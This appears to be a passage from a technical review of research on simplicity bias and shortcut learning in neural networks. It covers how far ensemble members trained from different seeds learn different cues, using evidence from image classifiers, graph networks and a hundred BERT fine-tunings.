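The follow-up, *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), searched for activation functions that would favour a chosen cue. An inner loop trained a network with a fixed activation function, and an outer loop adjusted that function to improve performance on validation images. Each round began from new random weights, so the function had to work across seeds.

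The shortcut test used joined images of digits and photographs like those of Shah and colleagues, but with ten classes. The networks could have learned to use either the digits or the photographs from the training data. Standard networks with rectified linear units used the digits and did no better than chance (10%) when only the photograph was informative. One learned activation function shifted the networks towards the photographs, and another shifted them further towards the digits.

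For each activation function, only one half of the validation image predicted the label, which was information the training images did not contain. An engineer who did not know which cue to favour could not have run the same search. Control over which cue the networks used was also incomplete. Accuracy on photographs stayed below that of a network trained on data where only the photograph was useful, and with enough training, the networks that had begun to use photographs came to rely mainly on the digits again.

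This drift goes the opposite way from the two-weight model with p = 0.95, where long training favours the reliable cue because it is the only one that fits every example. In the joined images, both halves fit every example, so returning to the simple cue adds no training error.

### Which explanations compete and which combine

Architecture is part of the volume explanation because it affects how much of the weight space relies on each cue. For example, changing the activation function changes which function each setting of the weights computes, and so changes the share of settings that rely on each cue.

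Volume and training dynamics are competing explanations, at least if each is meant to be complete. If volume were enough, any method of finding weights that fit the data would usually produce a network that relies on the simple cue, even without gradients. The results of Mingard and colleagues support this as a first approximation. But the drift back to digits in the 2025 experiment is hard to explain by volume alone, because the architecture and the data stayed the same while the networks' reliance on each cue changed. Spectral decoupling is weaker evidence for dynamics than it first appears. Its output penalty keeps gradients available for the second cue, but it also changes which weight settings have a low loss, so the volume explanation would predict a different result too.

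Most likely, the architecture makes simple functions common, and training then strengthens or weakens their advantage. Teney and colleagues take a similar position and say their results do not rule out biases from gradient descent.

Short descriptions and fast learning are also closely related. Marty and colleagues estimate a cue's description length by adding up the extra loss a network incurs on new examples while it is still learning the cue, so a cue that takes few examples to learn counts as simple by definition. They used this measure to predict the dataset size at which networks would switch cues, and the predictions correlated with the observed switching points at 0.976. This is strong evidence that the measure is useful, but we can't use it to determine whether a cue wins because it is quick to learn or because it occupies more of the weight space.

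The rival explanations predict different things about rare seeds. In the theory of Pezeshki and colleagues, which covers very wide networks trained with a penalty on large weights, every seed leads to the same solution, so q is zero if that solution relies on colour. In the volume explanation, q is positive as long as shape-reliant networks occupy some of the weight space that training can reach, though q may be extremely small. Several of these experiments used ten runs, which is too few to distinguish the two explanations.

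## How far members make the same mistakes

If a training recipe leads almost every seed to the same cue, the members of an ensemble should make many of the same mistakes. They still disagree on some images. Researchers attribute this either to members learning rival rules for the task or to members learning much the same rule and differing by chance on borderline images. Disagreement can reveal that the training data left the answer open only when members have learned rival rules, because otherwise no member represents the alternative.

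### Disagreement between networks with unrelated errors

Fort and colleagues calculated how often two networks would disagree if their errors were unrelated. Suppose the task has C labels and the networks have accuracies a and b. An image can then have three outcomes:

- Both networks are right, so they agree.
- One is right and the other wrong, with probability a(1 − b) + (1 − a)b, so they disagree.
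- Both are wrong, with probability (1 − a)(1 − b). If every wrong label is equally likely, they choose the same one with probability 1/(C − 1) and otherwise disagree.

The expected disagreement is therefore

d = a(1 − b) + (1 − a)b + (1 − a)(1 − b)(C − 2)/(C − 1).

D'Amour and colleagues measured how often their networks disagreed but did not compare the results with this formula. Their ResNet-50 networks were 75.9% accurate on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, so the formula gives

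2(0.759)(0.241) + (0.241)²(998/999) ≈ 0.42.

Pairs of these networks actually disagreed on 16% of the images. For the pretrained BiT networks, which were 86.2% accurate, the formula predicts 26% disagreement, but the measured figure was 6.4%. The assumption about wrong labels is unrealistic, since a network is more likely to mistake a terrier for another breed of terrier than for a teapot, but it has little effect on the prediction. If two ResNet-50 networks always chose the same wrong label when both were wrong, we would still expect them to disagree on 37% of the images.

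The members' errors clearly overlap, but this doesn't prove that they share a shortcut. Some images are harder than others, and that alone lowers disagreement. Let p be the share of seeds that label a given image correctly. Two random seeds split on that image, one right and one wrong, with probability 2p(1 − p). Averaged over all images, this is

2a(1 − a) − 2 × (variance of p across images),

so any variation in difficulty brings disagreement below the level for unrelated errors.

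Meding (2021), in *Trivial or impossible*, found that this variation is large on ImageNet. Every network in the comparison labelled 46.0% of the images correctly, and every network got another 11.5% wrong, leaving 42.5% on which networks could differ. If we apply these shares to ResNet-50, it must be right on about 70% of the contested images to reach 75.9% overall. Two such networks with unrelated errors on the contested images would split on

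0.425 × 2 × 0.70 × 0.30 ≈ 18%

of all images, about half of the 37% we would expect if all images were equally hard. Differences in difficulty could therefore account for most of the gap. The estimate is rough because Meding's networks differed in more than their seed.

The same problem affects error consistency, which *Beyond accuracy* (2020) introduced to compare the mistakes of people and networks. It applies Cohen's kappa to whether each classifier is right or wrong. The paper interprets a score above 0, the level expected by chance, as a sign of similar strategies. D'Amour and colleagues' figures imply a kappa of at least 0.56 for ResNet-50 and at least 0.73 for BiT. But the two networks in the example above would score about 0.5, even though their errors on the contested images are unrelated.

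It also matters why an image is hard. The object may be tiny or half hidden, or the image may be hard only because a cue that every network uses points to the wrong label. People could predict with 81.4% accuracy which images were trivial for the networks and which were impossible, which suggests that much of the difficulty is visible in the image. That doesn't rule out a shared cue, since a person might also notice that an object has an unusual background.

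### The order in which networks learn

Members already make the same mistakes early in training. Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2020), in *Let's Agree to Agree*, trained 27 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet and recorded the share that labelled each image correctly at each stage. If their errors were unrelated, the shares would cluster around the average accuracy, and at 76% accuracy all 27 copies would be right on only about 0.06% of images. Instead, the shares were concentrated near 0 and 1 throughout training. After the first few passes through the data, nearly all the copies were right about the same small group of images and wrong about most of the others. The group they got right grew as training continued.

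To compare learning orders, Hacohen and colleagues averaged the share of networks that classified each image correctly over the whole of training, so images learned early scored high. Scores from two separate groups of 13 ResNet-50 networks had a correlation of 0.99. ResNet-50's scores also had a correlation of 0.97 with those of DenseNet, another modern design, and 0.87 with those of AlexNet, an older one with almost twice the error rate. ResNet-50 first learned the images that AlexNet could learn, then learned others. Training on different random portions of a dataset produced nearly the same order.

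Networks did not learn examples in a common order when trained on artificial images of striped patches, points drawn from two overlapping clouds, or photographs with random labels. AdaBoost, which combines many simple classifiers, learned CIFAR-10 images in an order that correlated at only 0.35 with the networks' order. Hacohen and colleagues conclude that the common order depends on both the natural data and the way neural networks learn.

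Pliushch, Mundt and colleagues (2021), in *When Deep Classifiers Agree*, repeated the work with a stricter measure:

agreement = (images that all networks label correctly) / (images that at least one labels correctly).

Accurate networks must agree to some extent. If five networks are each 90% accurate, at most half of the images can be misclassified by any of them, so all five are right on at least half. Agreement exceeded this minimum for five copies of the same network and across four architectures, from the small LeNet5 to DenseNet121. Pliushch and colleagues also found agreement when the labels were random, unlike Hacohen and colleagues, and suggest that the structure of the images is responsible. The studies used different measures, data and training settings, so it isn't clear why their results differ.

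They also looked for properties that make an image easy to learn. On Pascal, a collection of everyday scenes, networks first learned images with little variation in brightness, few distinct regions and large objects. The order was reversed on a collection of textures and, less strongly, on ImageNet, so networks don't always learn simple images first. This doesn't contradict simplicity bias, which concerns the rule a network learns, because a busy image may contain plenty of texture that a simple rule can use.

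If members shared a cue, we would expect them to learn examples in a similar order. Networks that rely on colour would all find brightly coloured digits easy, while networks that rely on shape would have trouble with badly drawn ones. In Shah and colleagues' control data, members relied on different but equally simple cues, and their mistakes were nearly independent. However, a dark or half-hidden object in a photograph may be hard to recognise by any cue, and neither study of learning order identified which cues the networks used.

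### Ensembles compared with single larger networks

If the members had learned rival rules, an ensemble should offer something that a single network can't. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, looked for such an advantage and found none. They measured the uncertainty of a prediction as

U = 1 − (sum of the squared probabilities of the labels),

which is 0 when a network is certain. An ensemble's uncertainty then splits exactly into two parts:

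U of the averaged prediction = average U of the members + diversity,

where diversity is the variance of the members' probabilities, added up over the labels.

In the earlier example, five fully confident members split four to one on the green 3. The ensemble's uncertainty is then 1 − 0.64 − 0.04 = 0.32, all of it from diversity. Members that had learned rival rules would confidently contradict each other in this way.

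Abe and colleagues tested ten ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 and three trained on ImageNet. As in earlier studies, ensemble members disagreed more on unfamiliar images than on ordinary ones. But the difference almost vanished when the researchers compared images on which the members' individual predictions were equally uncertain. The members disagreed more on unfamiliar images because their individual predictions were less certain. Abe and colleagues therefore warn against treating disagreement as a separate measure of epistemic uncertainty.

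They also compared an ensemble of four small networks with one larger network that performed equally well overall. For each image, they calculated how much the ensemble and the larger network each improved on a single small network. These improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on ordinary images and 0.76 on a newly collected test set. Disagreement between small networks seems largely to identify images that a larger network would handle better.

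The last test compared the robustness of ensembles and single networks. A network's accuracy on ordinary images usually predicts its accuracy on a shifted dataset, and when the two are plotted against each other, many different networks lie close to a straight line. A method is "effectively robust" if it does better on the shifted data than the line predicts. The ensembles fell on the same line as single networks. So did ensembles that combined different architectures of similar accuracy.

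The robustness result is weaker evidence about rival rules than the diversity result. If four members of an ensemble relied on colour and one on shape, the ensemble would still mislabel the green 3, so the member that had learned the intended rule would affect the ensemble's diversity but not its accuracy. However, the shifted images in these tests were mostly blurred, noisy or newly collected examples of the same classes, and few would contain cues that point to different labels. Confident members can contradict each other on other inputs, as they did on Wimmer and colleagues' colourless zeros.

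### Differences between seeds as noise

Jordan (2023) argues in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets* that most differences in accuracy between runs are noise from the limited size of the test set. In the main experiment, Jordan trained a small residual network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10. Average accuracy was 94.42%, and the best run beat the worst by 1.4 points. To find out whether lucky seeds produce better networks, Jordan split the test set in half. The best quarter of runs on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other. Jordan estimates that on an unlimited supply of similar images, the networks' accuracy would have a standard deviation of just 0.033 points.

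Jordan also found that a run's errors on different images were almost independent, so knowing that it got one image wrong barely helps predict whether it got another wrong. For example, 36.2% of the networks labelled one image correctly and 60.7% labelled another correctly. If these results were independent, 21.97% would have labelled both correctly, and the actual figure was 21.83%. Of about 50 million pairs of test images, only five differed by more than two percentage points from the figure expected under independence. Members' errors can still be correlated, since all members may be likely to fail on the same hard images even if each run's failures vary by chance.

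This is strong evidence against one form of the rival-rules view. Suppose a share q of seeds learn a different rule, and only those networks label two images correctly. A share q of runs would be right about both images, whereas independence predicts q². The difference, q(1 − q), is more than two percentage points unless q is below about 2% or above about 98%. Since Jordan found only five pairs with a difference that large, the CIFAR-10 test set can contain very few images that cleanly separate two common groups of networks.

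Variation between runs also follows from the calibration condition of Jiang and colleagues. On two-label images that a share c of seeds call "high", that condition makes the expected error 2c(1 − c). The variance of a single network's error on one such image is half as much, c(1 − c). If errors on different images are independent, the variance of accuracy on a test set of n images is therefore

(average error) / 2n.

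With an error rate of 10% and 10,000 images, the formula gives a standard deviation of 0.22 percentage points. Jordan tested it on 511 two-label tasks made from CIFAR-10, and it predicted the observed variation almost perfectly.

Even a tiny change at the start of training can produce these differences. Jordan took pairs of networks with the same seed and multiplied one randomly chosen weight in one of them by 1.001. After long training, the pairs disagreed on 5.14% of test images, compared with 5.19% for pairs with different seeds. This suggests that training amplifies small differences, whatever their source. The differences may not be harmless, since a small change could in principle also determine which of two cues a network learns.

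### What the stress tests add

The ordinary CIFAR-10 images give little information about a shortcut that works on almost all of them, just as ordinary coloured digits don't separate colour-reliant networks from shape-reliant ones. Jordan's own results on shifted data show that seeds can make a real difference there. The estimates come from 1,000 ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet:

| Test images | Standard deviation of true accuracy between seeds |
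|---|---|
| ImageNet validation set | 0.034 points |
| ImageNet-V2 (collected to match ImageNet) | 0.071 points |
| ObjectNet (objects in unusual positions and settings) | 0.179 points |
| ImageNet-R (renditions such as drawings) | 0.181 points |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.257 points |

D'Amour and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by a different method. They compared how much accuracy varied between networks with how much it would vary if errors fell on networks at random. Chance could easily explain the variation on ordinary ImageNet images (p = 0.20 for ResNet-50 and 0.47 for BiT), but not on ObjectNet (p = 0.002 and below 0.001). In their study of eye disease, two networks that differed only in their fine-tuning seed had nearly identical calibration on every familiar type of camera, but clearly differed on an unfamiliar one.

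The noise view therefore describes average accuracy on ordinary data well but fails under distribution shift. Some differences between networks are also consistent across datasets. In Jordan's experiment, networks that did well on ImageNet-Sketch tended to do well on ImageNet-R (R² = 0.14), which also contains many sketch-like images. Their accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch was unrelated to their accuracy on ObjectNet. Perhaps some seeds produce networks that rely more on outlines, though Jordan did not test this and says the cause of the extra variation is unknown.

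Members' errors also overlap less on ObjectNet but are still far from independent. The table shows the results of Fort and colleagues' formula for both test sets, using 113 classes for ObjectNet.

| Networks and test images | Accuracy | Disagreement if errors were unrelated | Measured disagreement | Measured / unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 75.9% | 42% | 16.0% | 0.38 |
| ResNet-50, ObjectNet | 25.9% | 93% | 50.9% | 0.55 |
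| BiT, ImageNet | 86.2% | 26% | 6.4% | 0.25 |
| BiT, ObjectNet | 52.0% | 73% | 25.3% | 0.35 |

The comparison is less reliable for ResNet-50 on ObjectNet. More than half of the predicted disagreement there comes from images that both networks get wrong, so the comparison depends heavily on the assumption that all wrong labels are equally likely.

As with pixelated images, the shared drop in accuracy is far larger than the spread between seeds. ResNet-50 loses 50 points on ObjectNet, while the standard deviation across seeds is about 0.2 points. If members do rely on different cues, this has little effect on their average accuracy.

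### Near-identical members in graph neural networks

Architecture can further reduce the differences between networks trained from different seeds. In *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026) studied networks that work on graphs, which are collections of linked nodes, such as the atoms in a molecule or the points on a road network. They examined a common design called message passing, in which each layer updates a node by combining its information with that of its neighbours.

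One study trained standard five-member ensembles on eight datasets and measured how much more probability each ensemble gave to the correct answers than a single network did. On classification tasks, the gain was below 1%, compared with about 20% in earlier studies of image classification. When the task was to predict a number, the gain was typically about 5% and reached 14% on one dataset. Ten-member ensembles gave almost the same results. On two datasets with deliberately shifted test data, the gain stayed below 3%.

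The members made nearly identical predictions, which Vieira and colleagues call epistemic collapse. To check whether the members also had similar weights, the researchers averaged the weights into a single network. The averaged network generally performed worse than an individual member, which suggests that the members had different weights but computed almost the same function.

Vieira and colleagues link the collapse to message passing, which tends to give neighbouring nodes similar predictions. They measure the roughness of a set of predictions f by its Dirichlet energy,

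E(f) = sum over all links of (difference between the two linked predictions)².

In the simplest version of their theorem, every member fits the labelled nodes exactly and the members' average energy is at most ρ. The argument has three steps:

- Let g be the difference between a member's predictions and the average prediction. It is zero at every labelled node, because all members agree there.
- A signal that is zero at the labelled nodes can't become large elsewhere without changing across some links. For a constant λ that depends on the graph, the sum of g² over all nodes is at most E(g)/λ. The constant is small when some nodes are poorly connected to labelled ones.
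- The average of E(g) equals the average energy of the members minus the energy of their average prediction. That prediction also fits the labels, so its energy is at least E_min, the lowest energy with which any predictions can fit them.

It follows that

total variance between members ≤ (ρ − E_min)/λ.

In a chain of three nodes whose ends are labelled 0 and 1, the smoothest prediction for the middle node is 0.5, so E_min is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, and λ is 2. If the members' average energy is at most 0.52, the variance at the middle node is at most 0.01, so the standard deviation is at most 0.1.

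An experiment on a chain of 100 nodes illustrates the effect. Ensemble members that were ordinary fully connected networks, which ignore the links, disagreed widely on the nodes between the labelled ones. Graph networks disagreed less, and deeper ones, which smooth more, barely disagreed. Among real datasets with numerical targets, the largest gain also came on one where linked nodes often have different values, so good predictions can't be very smooth.

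The bound does not fully explain the collapse. It covers only node predictions, but members also agreed closely on whole-graph tasks. It also assumes that the trained networks are smooth and doesn't describe how training chooses between smooth solutions. On the road network, the ensemble's uncertainty estimates were worse than a constant guess, while those from a Bayesian version of the same type of neural network were slightly better. Message passing therefore allows more useful variation than the ensemble had.

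The study shows that an architecture can make members agree regardless of their starting weights, so an ensemble method that works for images may fail elsewhere. It doesn't show that the members share a shortcut, because the bound applies equally to smooth predictions based on the intended cue, and none of the experiments included two competing cues or conflict inputs. Members could rely on different properties of the nodes and still agree if those properties predicted the same answers in the test data.

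## When seeds split between cues and when they agree

Ensemble members sometimes learn different cues and sometimes all learn the same one, so each of the three views may be right about some situations. Much of the difference could come from how evenly matched the cues are during training and what kind of input we use to compare members. When two cues are nearly tied, the seed may determine which one a member learns, but it has little influence when one cue has a clear advantage. Members that share a cue should agree on conflict inputs, but they may disagree when the cue is missing.

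### Near ties and clear winners

Members of Shah and colleagues' ensembles learned different slabs when all the slabs were equally simple, and the same linear coordinate when there was one. Most real cues fall between these extremes and differ in how well they predict the label. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) therefore separate two properties of a cue. Its predictivity is the share of examples for which it indicates the right label, and its availability is how easily a network can extract it from the input.

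The inputs are lists of 100 numbers that contain two hidden cues. The core cue is right for 90% of examples, and the shortcut is right for at most 90%. The researchers multiply each cue by an amplification factor before adding it to the input. A larger factor makes a cue more prominent but not more reliable. They then test each trained network on a grid of cue values and score its answers from −1, if they follow only the core cue, to 1, if they follow only the shortcut. The shortcut bias is this score minus that of the statistically optimal classifier.

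When both cues were 90% predictive, the networks relied more on the one with greater amplification. With enough amplification, they relied more on the shortcut even when it was less predictive. This bias was larger in deeper networks and small in linear ones, so one architecture can rely on two cues about equally while another strongly favours one of them. Results were similar with images. A ResNet-18 relied more on a coloured circle than on an equally predictive coloured square when the circle was larger. In photographs of birds pasted onto land or water, networks relied less on the background when the researchers enlarged the bird or removed the background's colour.

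Hermann and colleagues also derive where the balance lies for a very wide network with one hidden layer of rectified linear units. Let a be a cue's amplification, and let μ be the distance of each class's average from zero, in standard deviations. The network is more sensitive to the shortcut than to the core cue when

a_shortcut × μ_shortcut > a_core × μ_core.

A cue that is 90% predictive has a μ of 1.28, and one that is 85% predictive has a μ of 1.04, so the two are tied when the shortcut's amplification is about 1.24 times the core cue's. The derivation relies on several approximations and predicts only which cue the network favours, not by how much. It also does not account for differences between seeds, because it describes a network so wide that its random starting weights average out.

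The experiments have the same gap because they report averages over ten runs. An average score of zero could come from ten networks that weigh both cues equally, or from five that follow only the shortcut and five that follow only the core cue. In an ensemble, the first ten would all follow whichever cue was stronger in a given input, while the two halves of the second ten would contradict each other.

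*Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) provides better evidence about seeds near a tie. It trained language models on sentences that fitted two rules equally well, one based on word order and the other on grammatical structure. Models learned the structural rule only when the training data included sentences with one clause nested inside another. With an intermediate mix of sentence types, the models did not settle on either rule. Their accuracy on ordinary test sentences was the same for every seed, but their behaviour on sentences where the two rules gave different answers varied between seeds and fluctuated during training.

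The share of seeds that follow each rule can also change more gradually than a few runs would suggest. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* trained models of increasing size to add numbers and tested them on longer numbers than they had seen. Accuracy across runs had two peaks, one for runs that succeeded and one for runs that failed. As the models grew, the average accuracy rose fairly smoothly, while the most common result jumped from failure to success. If competing cues behave the same way, an engineer who trains one network per setting will see an abrupt switch from one cue to the other. A five-member ensemble would reveal the split most reliably near the middle of the transition, where half the seeds follow each cue and all five members follow the same one only about 6% of the time.

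### Members that share a cue but not a prediction

In the coloured-digit experiment by Wimmer and colleagues, the members of three-model ensembles disagreed almost as much as they could on colourless zeros, which seems at first to contradict the view that members share the simplest cue. The researchers take such conflict as a sign of shortcut learning, because at most one of the contradictory members can have found the true relationship.

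However, all three members plausibly relied on colour and gave arbitrary answers without it. Colour images normally store separate values for red, green and blue, and a white digit contains all three in equal amounts. It would therefore give a colour-reliant network evidence for all three classes at once.

A small difference in weights could then produce a confident answer. Suppose one member gives the "red" class a score of 30 for a full amount of red, the "green" class 25 for green and the "blue" class 24 for blue. It labels every coloured digit correctly. For a white digit the scores are 30, 25 and 24, so its confidence in the "red" class is

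1 / (1 + e^(−5) + e^(−6)) ≈ 99%.

Another member might score 25, 30 and 24, and would be equally confident in "green". The two members rely on the same cue and agree on every coloured digit but disagree on every white one.

Wimmer and colleagues did not measure which cue each member used, but their accuracy figures support this reading. They also tested the ensembles on black-and-white images of the digits 1 to 9:

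| Share of training images with the colour cue | Accuracy on black-and-white digits |
|---|---|
| None | 97% |
| 50% | 95% |
| 95% | 67% |
| 100% | 41% |

Guessing would give 33% accuracy, so the ensembles in the last row had apparently learned little about shape. If one of three members had recognised shapes perfectly while the others guessed with full confidence, we would expect about 63%. But the unfamiliar white ink might have disrupted a network that did use shape, so the comparison isn't conclusive.

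The amount of disagreement is also less surprising than it seems. Wimmer and colleagues describe conflict on most of the zeros, but they plot distributions for only the least confident 20% of predictions. If three members each picked one of three classes at random, all three would differ on 6/27, or 22%, of images, which is enough to fill the plotted 20% with complete disagreement.

When the shortcut was a single coloured pixel in the top left corner, members disagreed less than they did with fully coloured digits. If the pixel predicted every label, they began to agree again later in training, which Wimmer and colleagues call a sort of model collapse. The ensembles scored 68% on digits without the pixel, with a standard error of 11 points, so at least some members had learned something about shape. Members may have agreed because they all assigned the shape of a zero to the same class, or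 because a missing pixel gave no evidence for any class and left them all with the same default answer. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) makes a theoretical argument that fits this account of shared cues. If the training objective determines a single predictor, as it does for logistic regression, disagreement between ensemble members falls to zero. If it does not, the disagreement is leftover randomness from the members' starting weights, and its size depends on a training setting. In either case, disagreement doesn't measure how much the data leave undetermined. In one example, the true probability of a label is either 10% or 90% (taking ε = 0.1), and the data don't determine which. An ideal ensemble would split evenly between the two, giving about 0.53 bits of mutual information, while an ensemble whose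 members had all converged on the same prediction would give none.

Strong disagreement on the zeros is still a useful sign to an engineer that the inputs are unfamiliar. Ensembles trained without any shortcut recognised digits far better, but their members rarely disagreed completely on the same zeros, so the warning was weaker.

### Known backgrounds and new ones

*When Do Deep Ensembles Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Hidayat, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, compares conflict inputs and cue-absent inputs more directly. Hidayat placed black digits on photographs. Each of the ten digits had its own set of N photographs in the training data, so a network could predict the label by recognising either the digit or the background. To use the background, it needed to memorise only ten photographs when N = 1, but 640 when N = 64.

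In the thesis, Hidayat tested the ensembles on two kinds of changed background. The shuffled test paired familiar photographs with the wrong digits, which created conflict inputs. The other test used only new photographs, so the background no longer indicated any particular label. The main experiments used LeNet, a small convolutional network, trained with squared error. Hidayat averaged the results over five versions of the dataset, with four training runs on each.

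| Photographs per digit | Training loss | Test backgrounds | One network | Ensemble of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Squared error | Shuffled | 37.5% | 42.1% |
| 4 | Squared error | New | 45.7% | 67.6% |
| 8 | Squared error | Shuffled | 71.3% | 88.4% |
| 8 | Cross-entropy | Shuffled | 38.2% | 37.3% |

With four photographs per digit, the ensemble gained 21.9 points on new backgrounds but only 4.6 on shuffled ones. We would expect this if most members had learned the background cue. Members that learned it all make the same mistake on a shuffled background, so averaging can't correct it, but their mistakes differ on a new background, so averaging cancels some of them. New photographs also change the images in other ways, though, so the two tests differ in more than the presence of the cue.

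The number of photographs also affects how closely matched the cues are. With very few, the networks almost always followed the background, and adding members did not help. With 32 or more, a single network already scored above 91% on the shuffled test. Adding members raised accuracy on that test most at eight photographs per digit, by 17.1 points (95% confidence interval 8.4 to 26.8), and most of that gain came from the second member. In this middle range, the accuracy of small ensembles also depended most on which members Hidayat picked, which suggests that the seeds differed there.

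At eight photographs per digit, one network's predictions matched the background's original label on 26.9% of shuffled images, compared with 16.3% for the ensemble. Some of these matches probably happened by chance. The ensemble's 88.4% accuracy and 16.3% match rate add up to more than 100%, so some shuffled backgrounds must have ended up with their original digit. A random shuffle of ten labels leaves one in place on average, so a network that completely ignored the background would still match it about 10% of the time. On that estimate, the ensemble removed more than half of the matches above that 10%.

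Hidayat measured this share only after averaging the members' probabilities, so we can't tell whether the improvement came from some members ignoring the background or from all of them using both cues to varying degrees.

The training loss made a large difference. With cross-entropy, which most classifiers use, an ensemble of eight did no better than one network at eight photographs per digit, and its largest gain at any setting was 5.3 points, at 16 per digit. Larger networks also kept following the background when there were more photographs to memorise. With eight per digit, two residual networks scored 13.0% and 26.6% on the shuffled test, compared with LeNet's 71.3%. The middle range where ensembles help may therefore be narrow, and its position depends on the network and the loss as well as the data.

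### One hundred fine-tunings of BERT

The clearest examples of seeds that lead to different behaviour come from language models. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT 100 times on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. All 100 networks began from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the starting weights of the final classifier and the order of the training examples. D'Amour and colleagues also repeated BERT's pretraining.

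On ordinary test pairs, the networks were between 83.6% and 84.8% accurate, and any two gave the same label 93.1% of the time on average. The researchers then used HANS, which tests whether a network relies on any of three shortcuts. The most revealing is word overlap, the assumption that a sentence implies any other sentence made from the same words. A network that relies on it will label "The lawyer visited the doctor" as implied by "The doctor visited the lawyer."

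On sentence pairs designed to defeat the word-overlap shortcut, accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%, but the spread varied widely by sentence type. The table shows four types for which the correct answer is that the first sentence does not imply the second. Its last column is 2m(1 − m), the maximum expected rate of disagreement between two randomly chosen models when average accuracy is m.

| First sentence | Second sentence | Range of accuracy | Average error | Highest possible average disagreement |
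|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tourist by the manager saw the artists | The artists saw the manager | 4–76% | 59% | 48% |
| The doctor visited the lawyer | The lawyer visited the doctor | 0–66% | 81% | 31% |
| The secretary that admired the senator saw the actor | The senator saw the actor | 0–23% | 93% | 13% |
| The student was stopped by the doctor | The student stopped the doctor | 0–4% | 99% | 2% |

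The members of an ensemble of these networks would often disagree about the first two types, which would alert an engineer that something was wrong. Nearly every network makes the same mistake on the passive sentences in the last row, so the engineer would get almost no warning. The same training recipe can therefore produce members that split on one kind of conflict input and agree on another.

McCoy and colleagues suggest that the loss landscape contains many equally attractive minima, so minor random choices determine where training ends. This near tie may occur because pretraining had already taught BERT a good deal about grammar, which made grammatical structure nearly as available as word overlap. The researchers did not measure availability, so this explanation is only a possibility. It is also incomplete, since the networks consistently failed on passives.

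A seed's success may also be hard to trace to a single cause. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) compared models from 266 pretraining seeds at nearly the same loss and found that they still generalised differently after fine-tuning. It then combined the starting weights of each of ten seeds with the data order of every other, in 90 further pretraining runs. A seed's original score predicted neither how its starting weights performed with other data orders (a correlation of −0.12) nor how its data order performed with other starting weights (0.02). The result depended on the combination, so an engineer could not simply reuse a "good" set of starting weights.

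### Do different cues mean separate regions?

The spread between BERT networks could reflect two distinct strategies or a continuous range. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) examined this by measuring the loss barriers between pairs of the same 100 networks, including barriers along only part of the straight line between them. Grouping the networks by barrier size produced two clusters, of 88 and 12 networks.

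The smaller cluster averaged 9.6% on the word-overlap pairs and the larger one 30.1%, but they were only half a point apart on the ordinary test. Networks in the smaller cluster behaved as if they ignored word order and grammar. Those in the larger one were more sensitive to grammar, but they tended to rely on a different shortcut, treating a sentence as if it implied every complete clause within it. So the seed partly determined which shortcut a network learned.

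*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes the division by barriers as essentially equivalent to the division by performance on these pairs, but the published figures suggest a looser connection. The standard deviation within the larger cluster was 11 points, and the difference between the clusters accounts for only about 30% of the total variance, so most of the spread is between networks in the same cluster. This supports both the idea of rival rules and D'Amour and colleagues' idea of different degrees of reliance.

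Juneja and colleagues again found two clusters among 100 networks trained to identify paraphrases, but the clusters differed only slightly on the stress test. As training continued, networks near the boundary sometimes moved to the larger cluster, while those well inside the smaller one stayed there. On a third task, judging whether sentences are grammatical, one network out of 48 was separate from the rest and did better on unfamiliar kinds of sentences. If that rate holds, about 90% of five-member ensembles will not contain such a network.

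Fine-tuned language models don't always form clusters. RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT but was pretrained for longer and with a slightly different objective. Its fine-tuned versions did much better on the word-overlap pairs and formed no clear clusters. Training BERT's classifier alone before fine-tuning the whole network also largely removed the clusters, probably because every run then began fine-tuning from a similar point.

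Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, studied barriers between image networks that rely on different cues. They consider two networks similar if changing the same properties of the input leaves the performance of both unaffected. In one experiment, they trained one network on photographs containing a small box whose position indicated the label, and another on photographs without the box. Moving the box at random greatly reduced the first network's accuracy but did not affect the second's. There was a barrier along the straight line between the two networks, even after the researchers had reordered the units to match. As in Scimeca and colleagues' experiments, a curved path between them had no barrier.

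Lubana and colleagues conjecture that if a barrier remains on the straight line after we account for symmetries such as reordering, the networks must use different cues. They prove this for a simplified case and support it with experiments on larger networks. But those networks had different training data, so the results don't show how often changing only the seed leads to a different cue.

The conjecture works in only one direction. Lubana and colleagues note that networks using different cues of similar complexity may still be linearly connected. When a barrier remains between networks trained from two seeds, as it did for Ainsworth and colleagues' networks of standard width, it is hard to tell whether the networks use different cues or the matching algorithm missed a better reordering. Testing the networks on conflict inputs is a more direct way to find out.

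Members fine-tuned from one network may also inherit its shortcut. Lubana and colleagues trained networks on data in which 80% of the images contained the box, then fine-tuned them on 2,500 images without it. With a small learning rate, the fine-tuned networks were still 98.4% accurate when the box indicated the right label but 15.7% accurate when the box was in a random position.

### Which conditions have direct evidence

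The evidence is strongest when one cue is much simpler or more available than the others, because Shah and colleagues and Scimeca and colleagues tested which cues individual networks used. Shah and colleagues also tested exact ties. The cases between these extremes are less certain. The experiments on grammatical rules show that seeds can diverge when the training data favour neither rule clearly, but none of the experiments here measures how close two cues must be before the seed can determine which one a network uses. Researchers could measure this by gradually changing the amplification of one of Hermann and colleagues' cues and scoring every network separately.

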